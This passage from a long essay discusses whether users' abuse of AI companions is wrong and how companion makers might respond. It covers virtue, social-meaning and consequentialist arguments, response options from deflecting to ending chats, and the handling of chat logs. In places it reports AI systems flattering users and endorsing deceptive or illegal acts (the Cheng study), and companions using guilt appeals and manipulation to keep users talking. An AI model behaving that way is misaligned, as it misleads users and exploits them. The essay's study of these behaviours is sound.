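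Coeckelbergh disputes the third premise. In *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?* (2021), he argues that deliberate wrongdoing also takes knowledge, because someone who means to do harm must understand what would cause it. He also argues that people can train virtue in a simulation, as pilots learn to fly in one, and that observers should praise kindness more readily. *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes the first experiment on whether observers condemn vice towards robots more than they praise virtue. Such an experiment can show how people judge, but not whether they judge badly, as Coeckelbergh argues they may.

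Sparrow's point about simulation is a weaker objection than it appears. He accepts that people might become kind by practising on a robot, and denies only that the practice is itself kindness, just as a trainee pilot can learn to fly in a simulator without actually flying.

The point about knowledge is more serious because it exposes a weakness in Sparrow's comparison with attempted murder. A bungling murderer believes that his victim can die. Daniel knows, or would say he knows, that Mia cannot be hurt, so he isn't attempting to hurt her. If he is being cruel, it must be because he enjoys the appearance of suffering. But then Sparrow needs to explain why enjoying the appearance of someone's happiness can't be kind. Sparrow partly explains this by allowing that a person who winces when someone kicks a robot dog may be showing real concern for dogs. By the same reasoning, a user who feels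 a pang at Mia's pleading may be showing real concern for people, even if his apology to her benefits nobody.

The difference between Sparrow's and Coeckelbergh's views affects how a company should judge its users. Sparrow's view implies that a hundred affectionate messages don't offset one night of degradation, so an average politeness score would be the wrong measure. The affectionate messages may be practice worth encouraging on Coeckelbergh's view.

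### "It's only fiction"

A user could reply that he is playing a part. Sparrow uses the term "magic circle" for the space of play and fantasy where ordinary moral criticism supposedly does not apply. Millions of people shoot characters in video games without anyone concluding that they are murderous. If those players can keep what they do in a game separate from who they are, so can someone who insults an imaginary girlfriend.

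The philosopher Morgan Luck showed in 2009 why this defence is harder to apply consistently than it looks. His "gamer's dilemma" begins with the fact that most people accept murder in a video game but would not accept a game in which the player molests a child:

1. If murder in a game is acceptable because it harms nobody real, then molesting a child in a game is acceptable for the same reason.
2. Most people think that molesting a child in a game is not acceptable.
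3. So they must accept both, reject both, or find some other moral difference between them.

One possible difference is what the player enjoys. Killing an enemy usually wins a battle or moves a story along, and few players dwell on the death. It is hard to see what someone acting out child abuse would enjoy other than the abuse. This doesn't fully solve the dilemma, because some players seek out cruelty for its own sake. Sparrow also observes that most societies are much more willing to criticise depictions of sexual violence than of other violence, so people's intuitions may simply be inconsistent.

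Still, what the user enjoys is a better test than whether the scene is fictional. It separates the user who plays a cruel jailer because the prison story needs one from the user who makes Mia beg because he likes to hear her beg. It also works if a user insists that his whole relationship with Mia is a story. He may be right, but if he writes the same scene of humiliation every night for a year, with hardly any plot, that is evidence of what he wants from it.

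### What abuse of a "girlfriend" expresses

An act can also be wrong because of what it communicates. Sparrow argues that acting out the rape of a robot that looks like a woman expresses contempt for women, whatever its effects and whatever the user has in mind. He mentions that psychological abuse of robots might be wrong for similar reasons, but he doesn't develop the point. Extended to companions, the argument would be:

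1. What an act represents depends on how the community would understand it, not on the private intentions of the person who does it.
2. The community would understand the sexual degradation of a companion presented as a girlfriend as a representation of the abuse of a woman.
3. To act out the abuse of a woman for pleasure is to express contempt for women.
4. It is wrong to express such contempt, even if it leads to no further harm.
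5. So it is wrong to degrade such a companion in this way for pleasure.

Sparrow argues that individuals don't get to decide what their actions mean, just as someone who uses a racial slur can't make it harmless by privately intending something else. A user's abuse can therefore express contempt for women even if he says he means nothing about them and merely enjoys insulting a piece of software. The argument is more convincing for sexual or sexist abuse, which made up much of the abuse in the ConvAbuse data, because the community would have little trouble reading contempt into it. It is less convincing for an insult like "You're useless, you got my manager's name wrong", even if the companion has a woman's name. It also doesn't cover someone who torments a male companion, unless the insults express contempt for some other group.

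Private abuse is also a problem for the argument from social meaning, because it is unclear to whom Daniel expresses anything when nobody else reads the chat. Sparrow could answer that building a robot to resemble a former partner seems wrong even if the former partner never finds out. But that intuition may be about the builder's character, in which case the argument from social meaning adds nothing to the argument from virtue.

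Sparrow's argument applies more clearly to companies than to users. He argues that designing a robot for users to rape expresses much more contempt than using one, because design takes a team, funding and sustained thought. Designers also face a dilemma, since a female robot that can refuse sex gives users a refusal to override, while one that always consents represents a woman who never says no. Companies face a similar choice between a companion that pleads and one that cheerfully puts up with anything. Sparrow suggests making the robot look enough like a machine that it no longer represents a woman. A company could do the same with a companion by giving it no gender or having it speak openly as software.

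Danaher argues in *Robotic Rape and Robotic Child Sexual Abuse* that the law could criminalise robots made and used to replicate those two crimes, even if the acts harm nobody. The case for legally punishing insults to a companion is much weaker, since insulting a person is usually legal.

### Adding up the effects

A consequentialist judges the abuse by its results, including the harm to other people, the relief to the user, any abuse of people that it prevents, and the drawbacks of trying to stop it. In an invented example, a company has 50,000 users who habitually abuse their companions. Over a year, the abuse leads 500 of them (1%) to treat the people around them worse. It brings relief to another 1,000 (2%), 100 of whom would otherwise have abused a person. The rest are unaffected.

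To compare these effects, someone has to decide how much each matters. Suppose that a year of worse behaviour does 10 units of harm to other people, that preventing a year of it does 10 units of good, and that a year of relief is worth 1 unit to the user. The net harm is then

10 × 500 − 10 × 100 − 1 × 1,000 = 3,000 units.

Now suppose that the company can halve the abuse, and with it all these effects, by monitoring chats and warning users. This costs 1,000 units in lost privacy, staff time and distress to people whom it warns by mistake. The policy prevents 1,500 units of harm, so it does 500 units of good overall. Changing one assumption at a time gives different answers:

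| Change to the example | Net harm from the abuse | Net benefit of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 500 |
| The abuse makes 0.5% of users worse, instead of 1% | 500 | −750 |
| The abuse makes 2% of users worse | 8,000 | 3,000 |
| Half of the relieved users would otherwise have abused a person, instead of a tenth | −1,000 | −1,500 |
| A year of worse behaviour counts for 5 units, instead of 10 | 1,000 | −500 |

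In the second and last rows, the abuse does more harm than good, but trying to stop it does more harm than it prevents. In the fourth row, the abuse does more good than harm. No existing study can show which row is closest to the truth.

Better studies would not easily settle the question either. Suppose 5% of comparable people start treating those around them noticeably worse each year for other reasons. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 6%, a trial would need about 8,100 people per group, several times as many as the large trial described in the previous section. An effect too rare for most trials to detect can still determine whether a policy is worthwhile.

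The 10 units of harm fall on partners, relatives and colleagues who never chose the app, while the relief goes to the user who abuses the companion. Someone might therefore give the harm more weight than the relief, and even perfect data could not show that they are wrong.

The consequentialist calculation may be easier for an individual user. The abuse in the original example does an average of only 0.06 units of harm per person a year across all 50,000 users, but Daniel's case may differ from the average. If he has noticed that he is more short-tempered with his girlfriend after an evening of shouting at Mia, he has better evidence about his own case than the company has, and a consequentialist would tell him to stop.

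### If the companion has interests of its own

All these arguments assume that Mia feels nothing. If she could suffer, abusing her would wrong her directly, and nobody would need to show that it harmed a person or revealed a vice. Sparrow's asymmetry would also disappear, because she could benefit from kindness.

Johnson and Verdicchio hold that talk of robot suffering can only be metaphorical. Danaher replies in Philosophical Disquisitions that behaviour is the best evidence anyone has of another being's feelings, including an animal's. He argues that if a machine consistently behaves as if it is sentient, and nothing else in its behaviour points the other way, people should treat it as having moral standing.

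A companion is a hard test for that view. It learned to produce pleas from text written by people who meant them, so it might plead whether or not it felt anything. It might also plead under one persona and laugh off the same insult under another, or return to cheerful small talk a minute later. Danaher could count such behaviour as evidence against its having feelings.

A consequentialist can take possible suffering by companions into account without first settling whether they can suffer. If each of the 50,000 users in the example abuses a companion 100 times a year, there are 5 million episodes a year. If there is a 1% chance that companions can suffer, and each episode would do 0.1 units of harm if they can, the expected harm is 5,000 units, more than the net harm to people in the original example. At a chance of one in 10,000, it is only 50 units. These probabilities are invented, like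 the other figures, but they show that even a small chance of suffering could change the verdict because the abuse happens so often.

The public seems to hold a mixed view. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 589 Americans to judge items from a list of 100 ways of using or treating AI. Thanking an AI assistant was the most acceptable, but respondents also accepted shutting down an AI that claims to be conscious and asks to continue existing.

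The possibility that Mia feels something weakens the case for a company to redesign her. Removing her displays of distress may prevent harm to people if she feels nothing, but if she does feel something, it would only hide the harm being done to her.

### Four cases

The arguments have different implications for the user and for the company:

| Argument | Implication for the user | Implication for the company |
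|---|---|---|
| Indirect duty | Avoid regular abuse if it makes you harsher with people | Find out whether it does, and remove features that make the abuse resemble abuse of a person |
| Virtue | Notice what you enjoy, and give up habits of cruelty | Don't build a companion that rewards contempt, and prefer guidance to bans |
| Social meaning | Don't act out contempt for women or any other group | Don't design or advertise a companion as a woman to degrade |
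| Consequentialist | Stop if other people end up worse off | Step in where the likely benefit exceeds the cost, and measure both |

On most of these arguments, a single angry outburst is excusable. When Daniel calls Mia useless after a bad day, the indirect-duty argument doesn't apply, because it concerns regular abuse. One message doesn't establish a vice either, since Sparrow says that character shows in what people tend to do, not in isolated incidents. In *Is it OK to kick a robot dog?* (2023), Sparrow even showed some sympathy for a young woman in Brisbane who kicked a dog-shaped robot in the head on a night out, and called her impulse "quintessentially human". Part of his sympathy came from the use of robots to police and spy on people, which doesn't excuse insulting a companion. The social-meaning argument would be stricter if Daniel had used a misogynistic slur, because even one slur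 expresses contempt. A consequentialist would expect almost no harm from the outburst and some from a warning by the company, so the company should leave his account alone.

The arguments differ most over habitual degradation that stays private. Suppose a user spends an hour every evening telling his companion that she is worthless, and enjoys her attempts to win him back. The case against him is strongest in virtue ethics. Cappuccio and colleagues think that someone who devotes much time and effort to brutalising sex robots is almost certainly vicious, and a milder version of that judgment fits this user. If his insults are about women, he also expresses contempt for them, though only to himself. Under the indirect-duty argument, he does wrong only if the habit makes him harsher with people. A consequentialist might even prefer that he continue if he would otherwise do the same to a wife.

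The arguments differ less about what the company should do. Cappuccio and colleagues don't want to censor what adults do in private with their robots, and they prefer good examples and thoughtful design to prohibitions. A consequentialist who is unsure of the effects would also start with modest measures that are easy to reverse. Both views support a companion that stops rewarding abuse with extra attention and affection, and perhaps ends the conversation. Neither view supports reporting the user merely for what he types to software. The company also has its own duty, because it may be earning subscription revenue from the habit. If it designed the companion to plead so that he would keep talking, it shares responsibility for the abuse.

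The case against abuse is stronger on every view when a user posts it for an audience, because other people are then involved. He is clearly addressing real readers, and showing them what he thinks is funny to do to a girlfriend. Cappuccio and colleagues warn that an abuser sets an example for others to imitate. David Levy, who writes about relationships with robots and is quoted by Sweeney, made a similar point about how people treat human-like conscious robots. The audience may also suffer. Nazir, Lebrun and Li (2023), in *Improving the acceptability of social robots*, cite studies in which people who witnessed bullying at work had a higher risk of depression, and research showing that people judge the abuse of a robot to be as immoral as the abuse of a human. They infer that it hardly matters to witnesses whether the victim can feel.

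That inference goes too far, because people can disapprove of something without being harmed by it, and forum members who applaud such posts are unlike employees who can't avoid a bully. But a post can reach thousands of people, so even a small average harm could outweigh any relief to its author. The user should keep the exchange private unless he is posting it to criticise the companion or ask for help. A company can't control Reddit, but it can keep such posts off its own forum and out of its advertising, and it can choose not to offer a button that turns a humiliating exchange into a picture to share.

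Supporters of all the arguments can approve of a survivor who uses a companion to rehearse confronting the man who beat her, even if her messages are the most furious of the four. She is practising how to stand up to him, and we shouldn't expect that habit to make her crueller. Her aim is courage or recovery, not pleasure in someone's pain. Coeckelbergh's comparison with a flight simulator fits her well, and she passes Sparrow's test of practical wisdom because she knows that the companion isn't the man and is using it for a purpose it can serve. A community that knew how the conversation began would not see contempt for men in it. For a consequentialist, the likely benefits are large, and the main risk is that the companion might play the man well enough to frighten her.

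Cappuccio and colleagues make a similar exception for a person who acts out violence on a robot in supervised therapy to overcome violent tendencies. Most companion apps provide no supervision, so the company should at least let her pause the exercise immediately and make sure the companion drops the role when she asks. It should also let her mark the conversation as a rehearsal, so nobody mistakes her for the man who degrades his companion every night.

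## Choosing how the companion responds to abuse

A companion's maker has six main options for how it responds to an insult. The table lists them from mildest to most severe, as responses to Daniel's message "You're useless, Mia", which he sent after Mia, his companion, got his manager's name wrong.

| Response | Example | What the log then contains |
|---|---|---|
| Play along | "You're right, I'm useless. I deserve it." | Abuse followed by agreement or submission |
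| Deflect | "Let me fix that. What is your manager's name?" | Abuse followed by ordinary help, as if nothing had happened |
| Express hurt | "That really hurts. Please don't leave me." | Abuse followed by distress or pleading |
| Object | "I'll help, but don't talk to me like that." | Abuse followed by a calm refusal to accept it |
| End the conversation | "I'm stopping here. We can talk again later." | A conversation that breaks off soon after the abuse |
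| Restrict the account | A warning or suspension from the company | Possibly no reply from the companion, but a penalty in the account data |

The last column matters if the company later trains a model on the log, because the model may learn to reply in the same way.

### Playing along

Playing along is the right response in some conversations. If a user and a companion are writing a prison story, the prisoner should beg when the jailer threatens him, and an objection from the companion would spoil the scene. Outside a story, playing along gives the user what he wants at that moment, which may not be what he wants overall. A user who makes his companion grovel at midnight might wish the next morning that it had refused. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) compares this kind of design to giving a cigarette to someone who wants one now but also wants to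 quit.

Knox and colleagues describe 18 traits that could make companions harmful, two of which bear directly on abuse. The first is tolerance of abusive behaviour. Like Guingrich and Graziano, they worry that users will practise harshness on a companion that tolerates it and then treat people the same way. They add that users may show less restraint when they know they are talking to software. The second is unconditional amiability, or always liking the user and never showing them strong negative emotion. The designers of XiaoIce, a popular chatbot, wanted it to be "always reliable, sympathetic, affectionate". Knox and colleagues worry that unconditional amiability removes the friction that leads people to correct their behaviour.

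They offer these claims as hypotheses and listed any trait they found plausibly harmful, so the list isn't separate evidence of spillover. The list does identify something companies can change, and many may have to, since Chu and colleagues found that companions in 2022 and 2023 often played along with harassment.

### What flattery does to apologies

The best experiments on agreeable chatbots are in a 2026 *Science* study by Myra Cheng of Stanford University and colleagues. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, the researchers first put requests for advice to 11 leading models. Some came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault. The researchers chose posts whose readers had largely agreed that the poster was in the wrong, such as one from someone who had left trash in a park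 with no bins. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases. They also endorsed 47% of a set of deceptive, immoral or illegal actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

The team then ran two types of experiment with more than 2,400 participants in total. In one, people imagined themselves as the person in a story about a conflict and read a reply from either a flattering model or a critical but polite one. In the other, people discussed a conflict of their own with a flattering or a non-flattering model. In both, the people who got flattery were more convinced they were right and less willing to apologize or change their behaviour. They also said they were more likely to use the chatbot again.

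These experiments are only indirect evidence about abuse of companions, because no participants were asked to insult the chatbot. The flattering models approved of what users had done to other people, whereas a tolerant companion just doesn't object to how the user treats it. A companion can also be tolerant without flattering anyone. Knox and colleagues point out that an unconditionally amiable companion might correct a user's facts and refuse harmful requests while staying just as warm. The experiments also measured what people said they would do after a brief exchange, not whether they apologized.

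The study applies more directly if Daniel tells Mia about a quarrel with his girlfriend and Mia assures him he did nothing wrong. That could make him treat his girlfriend worse even if he is always polite to Mia. The results may also offer some support for objecting. The study's comparison model criticized people or at least didn't flatter them, so part of the difference may come from honest replies making people more willing to apologize.

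### Deflecting

About half of the hostile messages in Searchable's data followed a mistake or misunderstanding by the chatbot, so deflection suits a large share of the hostility that general chatbots receive. The most useful reply is to correct the mistake. 24 Канал reports that users in the same data got much worse results from aggressive outbursts than from calm clarifications. People may lose their temper mainly over problems the chatbot can't solve, so this doesn't prove that insults make the answers worse. But a companion that asks Daniel for the right name lets him end the quarrel quickly.

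The main drawback of deflection is that it can look like acceptance. In 2017, journalists sent insults and sexual demands to Siri, Alexa, Cortana and Google Assistant, which tended to reply coyly or submissively. When a user called Siri a bitch, one of its answers was "I'd blush if I could". UNESCO used that line as the title of a 2019 report on women and digital skills, and argued in it that female-voiced assistants that put up with abuse reinforce the belief that women should do the same. The journalists did not test whether the assistants' replies changed how anyone treated women.

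Amanda Cercas Curry and Verena Rieser compared chatbots more systematically in *#MeToo Alexa* (2018), testing how different kinds answered sexual harassment. Commercial assistants mostly avoided answering, and chatbots with hand-written rules often deflected. Chatbots that had learned their replies from data were often incoherent, and some of their answers came across as flirtatious or aggressive. Today's companions also learn from data. They are far more coherent, but a company can't assume they will respond sensibly to abuse unless it has trained and tested them for that.

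Deflection can also acknowledge the user's anger. *Empathy Is All You Need* (Hyojin Chin and colleagues, 2020) compared a chatbot that avoided the subject of the abuse, one that responded with empathy and one that retaliated. People reported more guilt and less anger with the empathetic chatbot. Less anger is a good sign, but neither result shows that people would be less abusive the following week. The Replika user who insulted his chatbot one day and apologized the next may well have felt guilty every time and still done it again.

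### Expressing hurt

A companion that says it is hurt most closely imitates how a person would respond, and this may stop users who had not thought about how they sounded. Knox and colleagues cite an experiment in which a small humanoid robot objected fearfully to being turned off. Participants left the robot on more often when it objected than when it didn't, and many of them gave compassion as a reason.

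The same reply rewards a user who enjoys cruelty by giving him the distress he wants. It can also make a user who doesn't enjoy cruelty feel too guilty to leave. Knox and colleagues describe people who felt guilty about leaving a Replika idle or deleting it. They also describe an analysis that found popular companions often answer a goodbye with guilt appeals or other manipulation. Daniel may have kept typing after Mia's plea out of guilt, even if the company counts the longer conversation as a success.

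Knox and colleagues recommend that companions avoid expressing fear, suffering or vulnerability by default, unless this serves a clear purpose that outweighs the harm. They make an exception for designers who really believe the companion has moral status. The recommendation is sound for companies that don't believe this. A company whose companion displays pain is encouraging users to believe something the company thinks is false. Such displays also work worst on the users whose behaviour is most worrying, and they leave many examples in the logs of a companion pleading in response to cruelty.

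### Objecting

An objection tells the user that the abuse isn't acceptable without showing him any suffering. In a 2019 study, *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, Cercas Curry and Rieser asked people to rate replies to abuse. Raters consistently scored polite refusals well, while their opinions of some other replies depended on their age and on how severe the abuse was. But the raters were onlookers, and a reply that seems appropriate to them could still enrage the person who typed the insult.

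Several projects have gone beyond polite refusal. In 2022, the beauty brand Lux released an add-on that made Alexa and Google Assistant answer sexist insults with insults of their own. In March 2024, Amazon's Italian branch and the charity ActionAid released one that let Alexa explain why a comment was sexist and give figures on the harm that verbal abuse does to women. Lima and Morisseau think that such projects mean well but will probably backfire. Their case has five parts:

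- **Nobody knows how large the problem is.** Without access to real conversations, researchers write the insults themselves and test the replies, or ask people to judge the exchanges. Neither method shows how often real users insult an assistant.
- **Many insults may be play.** People like to provoke and tease a machine, and amateur developers have published free Alexa add-ons that let it insult or tease its owner. Joking may help some people feel at ease with artificial agents, and swearing may be a harmless way to release tension.
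- **Scolding may provoke resistance.** People who feel that someone is trying to control them sometimes do the forbidden thing to regain a sense of freedom, which psychologists call reactance. A lecture from Alexa could therefore produce more of the behaviour it condemns.
- **Treating an insult to Alexa like the harassment of a woman can trivialize harassment.** In 2019, the computer-generated influencer Miquela posted a video about a sexual assault "she" had experienced, and many people found it exploitative.
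- **The replies are cheap publicity.** A company can reprogram an assistant and look progressive without changing how it treats women. In a 2023 survey by the Fawcett Society, a British charity, 72% of women in technology jobs had experienced sexism at work.

The first point is weaker now than when they made it, because Searchable's figures show that insulting a general chatbot is not rare. But we can learn little from those figures about voice assistants or companions, and nothing about how many of the insults were playful. The second point is a good reason not to punish a single insult. It is less convincing when someone degrades the same companion every night, although some teasing is habitual too.

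The claim about reactance matters most for choosing a reply, but there is little evidence for it. Lima and Morisseau cite a study of 1,486 Chinese students, who found overtly positive portrayals of gender patronizing. That study doesn't show how an angry user would react to a chatbot that had just objected to an insult. They also mention contrary evidence from an experiment in which a robot that behaved in a feminist way seemed more credible to girls and reduced gender bias among boys.

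A short objection may provoke less resistance than a lecture. "Don't talk to me like that" is about this conversation, whereas citing statistics about violence against women implies that the user belongs to a group of abusers. The short objection also avoids the false comparison that Lima and Morisseau criticize, because the companion doesn't claim to have suffered what a woman would. It may suit a companion better than a voice assistant, since a user who has chosen to talk to a "partner" might expect her to object. No one has tested whether users accept a short objection more readily, but the trial outlined earlier, in which some users would get a companion that objects, could show whether they do.

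Lima and Morisseau argue that a stock answer to abuse can make the abuse seem normal, even though the answer is only a developer's choice. They would prefer neutral replies such as "This could be misinterpreted" to the coy ones of 2017, and they want developers to say openly when a reply is meant to educate. They suggest that a system that recognizes tone of voice could calm a tense exchange before the user becomes defensive.

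The advice about openness is good, and a companion company could follow it by explaining in the app how the companion responds to insults and why. The neutral reply fits an ambiguous joke, but it would sound absurd to someone who has just spent an hour telling his companion that she is worthless. Lima and Morisseau also rely on the idea that people see an AI as having no opinions, which is harder to believe about a companion with a persona, a memory and declared feelings for the user.

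### Ending the conversation

If a user ignores an objection, the companion can stop replying. The best-documented example is Claude, a general assistant that some people use as a companion. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (August 2025) announced that both models could end conversations in the company's consumer apps. Anthropic developed the feature mainly out of concern for the models' possible welfare, and secondarily for safety. It said it was highly uncertain whether Claude had any moral status, but wanted to take precautions that were easy to take in case it did. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 showed what Anthropic called apparent distress when users sought harmful content, and in simulations it tended to end such conversations when it could.

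Anthropic told Claude to end a conversation only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect it had failed, or when a user asked it to. It told Claude not to do this if the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or someone else. This exception matters for companions too, because a person in a crisis may be hostile to whoever is trying to help, and may be talking to no one but the companion. Some users will learn to exploit the exception, but cutting off someone in danger would be worse.

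The feature is mild, since a user whose conversation Claude ends can't send new messages in it but can immediately start another. The user can also edit an earlier message and continue from there, an option Anthropic added so that people wouldn't lose long conversations. This also lets an abusive user undo the ending and try a different insult. Knox and colleagues worry that users who can similarly reset a companion to an earlier state might erase a conflict instead of learning to repair it.

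This makes the feature a weak test of whether consequences change users. It also makes abuse per conversation a misleading measure. Suppose a user used to send 40 abusive messages in one conversation, and now sends 10 in each of four conversations because Claude ends each one. The number per conversation has fallen by 75%, but the total is still 40. A company should count abusive messages per user per week and check how many users have left, because someone who moves to another app will appear to have stopped.

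A companion needs a different version of the feature, because many companion apps have one continuous conversation with a persona that remembers the user. Closing it permanently could feel like a death or a breakup, but closing it would be meaningless if the user could immediately start a new chat with the same persona. Knox and colleagues suggest a temporary timeout after abusive exchanges. An hour's pause would interrupt an outburst, give the user time to calm down and leave the relationship intact.

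They also suggest that the companion could become noticeably less engaged until the user tries to make amends. That is riskier, because a companion that withholds warmth until its user apologizes is imitating a sulking partner, and the user might apologize only to get the affection back. It also fits poorly with their own advice that companions should be secure and undemanding. A pause of fixed length, which ends whether or not the user apologizes, avoids this problem.

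### Requiring repeated abuse

Anthropic's condition that other attempts must fail first also protects users from mistakes. Suppose that a company uses the imaginary classifier from the section on measurement, which catches 90% of abusive messages and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. A companion that paused the conversation at the first flag would be reacting wrongly to one harmless message in 50. The company could instead wait until the classifier has flagged at least three of the last five messages. If each message has a chance q of getting a flag, and the flags are independent of one another, the chance that five messages trigger a pause is

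10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵.

The chance that the rule triggers is about 1 in 13,000 for five harmless messages (q = 0.02) and 99% for five abusive ones (q = 0.9). Waiting for repetition therefore makes the rule more lenient towards ordinary users and more reliable against sustained abuse.

The calculation doesn't hold for dark fiction, where the same features of the text cause repeated false flags. If the classifier wrongly flags 60% of a jailer's lines in a prison story, the rule would interrupt 68% of runs of five such lines. Requiring repeated flags can't solve this, so the companion needs to check the earlier conversation for a fictional setting before it objects or pauses. It should make the same check when a survivor is rehearsing a confrontation with her former partner.

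A model may also fail to end a chat when it should. *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*, an article in The Decoder, reports that Claude kept talking when a reporter tried to make it end a chat. One attempt isn't enough to show how often this happens, and Anthropic had said that nearly all users would never encounter the feature.

### Restricting the account

A warning, a limit on use or a suspension applies across all of a user's conversations, so he can't avoid it by opening a new chat. It may be the only option that affects someone who treats each ended chat as a game. It is also the most harmful option when the company misjudges a user. A lonely user could lose the companion he talks to most, and if abusing a companion substitutes for abusing people, a user who loses access might take out his anger on a person. The company may also lose its chance to help, since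 the user can open an account with a more permissive competitor within minutes.

Anthropic has moved cautiously in this direction. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on October 8, announced rules on abusive behaviour towards its models, which took effect on November 12. The policy prohibits "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" (Goa, 2026, *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*). Anthropic says it applies only in extreme cases, when users are repeatedly cruel for no discernible purpose. Ordinary frustration, dark creative writing and research on the models are exempt. These exemptions cover most conduct that could be mistaken for abuse in a log, but it is unclear whether a user's own amusement counts as a purpose.

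*Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (Sood, 2026) reports an Anthropic employee as saying that Claude's ability to end conversations would remain the main way to enforce the rule on cruelty. Sood also notes that the rule's wording doesn't mention bans. But Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) lets the company warn users, or slow, limit, suspend or end their access, if it suspects them of breaking any of its rules. A persistently cruel user could therefore lose their account, even if Anthropic doesn't intend this as the usual outcome.

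Makers of social chatbots have penalized abusive users for longer. Steve Worswick, who developed the chatbot Kuki (formerly Mitsuku), has described giving abusive users several warnings before banning them. The South Korean company Scatter Lab added warnings and restrictions for abusive users when it relaunched its chatbot Lee Luda in 2022. In Kuyda's example of Replika pushing back, also from 2022, the chatbot objected verbally. Worswick and Scatter Lab treat abuse as a breach of the service's rules, whereas in Kuyda's example the companion handles it within the relationship.

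### What companies don't publish

Goa found no published figures on how often Claude ends a conversation. Companion companies don't appear to publish equivalent figures, the number of their warnings and bans that were mistakes, or comparisons of how users behave after different replies. A company could make such a comparison fairly easily by randomly assigning users to a companion that deflects or one that objects, then counting each user's abusive messages over the next three months.

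Such a test would show which reply reduces abuse of the companion, but not which makes people kinder to one another. It could even favor a reply that makes them less kind. If the companion's objection drives a user off the app and he starts shouting at his girlfriend, the company will see one fewer abusive user. The company should therefore publish how many users left in each group as well as how many became less abusive, and an independent trial like the one outlined earlier should measure the effects on other people.

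### A sensible default

Until there is better evidence, a company should begin with the mildest response that doesn't reward the abuse. If an insult follows a mistake, the companion should correct the mistake and say nothing about the insult. If the insults continue, it should object once, in a sentence, and offer to change the subject or help the user calm down. If the user still continues, it should pause the conversation for an hour, unless he may be in danger or the messages are part of a story or a rehearsal. The company should restrict an account only after repeated pauses have failed and a person has read enough of the conversations to rule out a mistake. Reading them requires the user's consent or a clear rule he could have known about in advance.

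Mia would then ask Daniel for his manager's name, and the quarrel would probably end there. The man who degrades his companion every evening would get an objection and then a pause, but no pleading to enjoy. He might get bored and stop, or he might look for an app whose companion still begs. The company could also let users choose a stricter setting while they are calm, such as a pause at the first insult. Only the user could switch it off, and only after a day's delay. A user who has noticed that he is harsher with his girlfriend after an evening of shouting at Mia could then act on it.

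## Deciding which logs a company may keep, train on or sell

Whatever Mia replies to Daniel, the exchange is already on the company's servers when he closes the app. Five questions, taken in this order, decide what the company may do with it:

1. Did the user agree that the company could train on the conversation?
2. Is the user a minor?
3. Does the log contain sensitive facts or name another person?
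4. How long may the company keep it?
5. May it pass to another owner?

The company can usually answer the first two questions from its account records. Answering the third requires a person or program to read the text, which is an intrusion, so the company should drop logs that fail the first two before anyone opens them.

Character.AI, a large companion company, now faces all five questions at once. Its app lets people talk to characters that they or other users have created. The company filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, and is selling the app and its AI models, along with the users' chat histories. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it said it would wind the platform down if nobody made a workable offer to keep it running.

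### Why abusive logs are hard cases

People who abuse a companion may draw on their own lives to do it, so their logs can contain information about other people. Even Daniel's outburst names his manager. The man who degrades a companion modelled on his ex-wife every night leaves a record of his sexual fantasies and of her appearance, her habits and perhaps the reasons the marriage ended. She didn't agree to this and probably doesn't know the record exists. A survivor who rehearses confronting a violent partner leaves details of her mental health and accusations against a man others could recognise.

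The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) describes intimate material in the Character.AI logs, including explicit sexual conversations and chats in which users told "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. Character.AI links each chat to the user's profile and IP address, and it gave risk scores to users it had flagged.

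Outsiders don't know what Character.AI's scores measured or how accurate they were. In the earlier hypothetical example, where 3% of messages were abusive, 42% of the classifier's flags were wrong. If a company attaches such flags to accounts and then sells the accounts, the buyer gets a list of supposedly abusive people, many of whom wrote dark fiction or swore at a mistake.

Removing names from chat logs protects users less than people expect. In *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026), Sydney Saubestre, a privacy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, explained that detailed conversations over several months can identify someone without a name, and that AI makes it easier to infer sensitive traits from them. For example, a neighbour might recognise someone from a log that mentions a small town, a job at the school and a divorce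 in March.

Still, a company should keep some abusive logs for a while. Users whose accounts it has restricted need their conversations in order to appeal. The company also needs some logs to measure its classifier's errors and to find out whether abuse decreases when the companion objects. None of these uses requires training a model on the logs or selling them.

### Whether the user agreed

Most large developers of general chatbots train on consumers' conversations unless the user opts out, but business customers get better terms. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says the company does not train on what business users type unless they opt in. A bank employee who asks ChatGPT about a spreadsheet at work therefore has more protection by default than someone who confides in it every night on a personal account.

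Anthropic adopted similar terms for its free and paid personal plans in August 2025. It asked users whether it could train on their chats, with the switch already set to "on", and eventually gave existing users until October 8 to choose. If they agreed, Anthropic could also keep the data for up to five years instead of 30 days. Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training* lists chats and coding sessions "you allow us to use" among the sources of its training data.

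Anthropic's change covered new conversations and any old ones that a user resumed. This rule is reasonable for an assistant, because people start a new chat for each task. But on a companion app with one continuous conversation, someone who had talked to Mia for three years might release the whole history for training by sending one more message.

Character.AI also trains on its users' interactions. The company acknowledges that the data may contain personal information, according to a disclosure cited in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, an opinion piece by Jones (2026). Terms.Law, which analyses privacy policies for consumers, found no universal opt-out in the company's policy. Users in the European Economic Area and the UK can opt out, but only for content they write afterwards, according to *Does Character.AI train on your data?*, a third-party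 summary by BAA Atlas.

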